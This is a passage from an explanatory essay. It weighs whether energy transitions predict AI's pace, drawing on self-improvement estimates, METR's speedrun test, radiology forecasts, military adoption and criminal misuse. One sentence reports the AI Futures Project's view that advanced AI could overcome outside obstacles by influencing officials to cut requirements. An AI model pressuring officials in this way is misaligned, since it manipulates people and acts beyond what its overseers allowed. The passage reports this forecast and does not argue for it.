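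Cunningham and colleagues compare the model with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive at the estimated rate and four times as productive at the threshold.

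The estimate is below the threshold, but it has been rising and is uncertain. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be wrong.

AI companies offer some direct evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents that can write entire files. This shows that AI does a lot of the coding, but the account comes from a company that sells coding agents, and code is only one input to research. If people still choose the experiments or wait for chips to run them on, faster coding may do little to speed up discovery.

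A test by METR found smaller effects. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, including time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models contributed little, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements, and the result applies only to those six models.

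Fast progress on AI tests would also not show whether that progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, for example because research was already very productive. Self-sustaining acceleration can also begin before anyone notices it. If companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole can reach self-sustaining acceleration even though no single company does.

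Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that becomes much better at AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work. In that case, progress on research tests could accelerate while most firms saw little difference. Shortages of data, computing or human judgement could also end an acceleration once it began.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard self-improvement as decisive because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. For example, a model can't remove a legal requirement by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects sufficiently advanced AI to overcome these outside obstacles too, for instance by influencing officials to reduce bureaucratic requirements. No past energy source could do this, so energy transitions don't help us decide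 who is right.

### Three separate inferences

Energy transitions are poor evidence about how fast AI capability will improve. Engines and lamps improved by a few per cent a year, while the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling in months. Recent AI trends, the supply of chips and estimates of how much AI helps researchers are better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use electricity to forecast capability either.

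Past energy transitions were a more reasonable guide to AI adoption before AI had a record of its own. The Census surveys now imply a turnover time of about nine years for American firms, and a forecaster should give that more weight than any figure for motors or locomotives. The surveys can't yet show what share of firms will eventually use AI, but energy transitions are little help with that either, because their peaks varied widely. Coal peaked at about 55% of world fuel, while electric motors reached about 90% of factory horsepower.

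The comparison with energy is strongest for system-wide change. Firms have had little time to reorganise around AI, so forecasters have to rely more on other technologies. Factory electrification is one of the few cases with good records, but its timetable needs adjusting for AI. Reorganisation could be faster with AI because office work can often change without a new building and AI may help with the process. But it could be slower because AI also affects medicine, law and other work where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators must approve changes. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

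The comparison would become much weaker if AI could do whole jobs as reliably as an employee. An employer could then fill a vacancy with AI without changing the rest of the firm. Radiology suggests that this may not happen as soon as AI does well on a job's main task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and that they apparently don't base this on anything radiologists are known to do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a collection of tasks. Medicine is heavily regulated, though, so other occupations could change faster.

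### Effects that need only a few users

Some important effects of a technology don't depend on how widely it spreads. Nuclear fission transformed warfare in 1945, when nuclear power's share of electricity was still zero. The first commercial reactor opened eleven years later.

AI could have similarly concentrated effects. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A decision by one of them could affect millions of people who have never used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their timetable doesn't apply to it.

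Criminals don't need AI to be widely adopted either. An attacker who wants an employee's password can use AI to search social media and write a convincing personal message. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't reliably prevent this by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. They would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour screening materials and controlling their purchase.

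But slow diffusion may be less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. One capable attacker can do serious damage, while protection may require thousands of organisations to change their systems. If organisations adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, attackers could have a long head start.

They answer that AI helps defenders too. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software, so that developers can fix the flaws before attackers use them. Some defences can also spread very quickly, as when an email provider improves its filter for every customer at once. But a flaw in a hospital's old equipment remains until somebody there updates or replaces the equipment.
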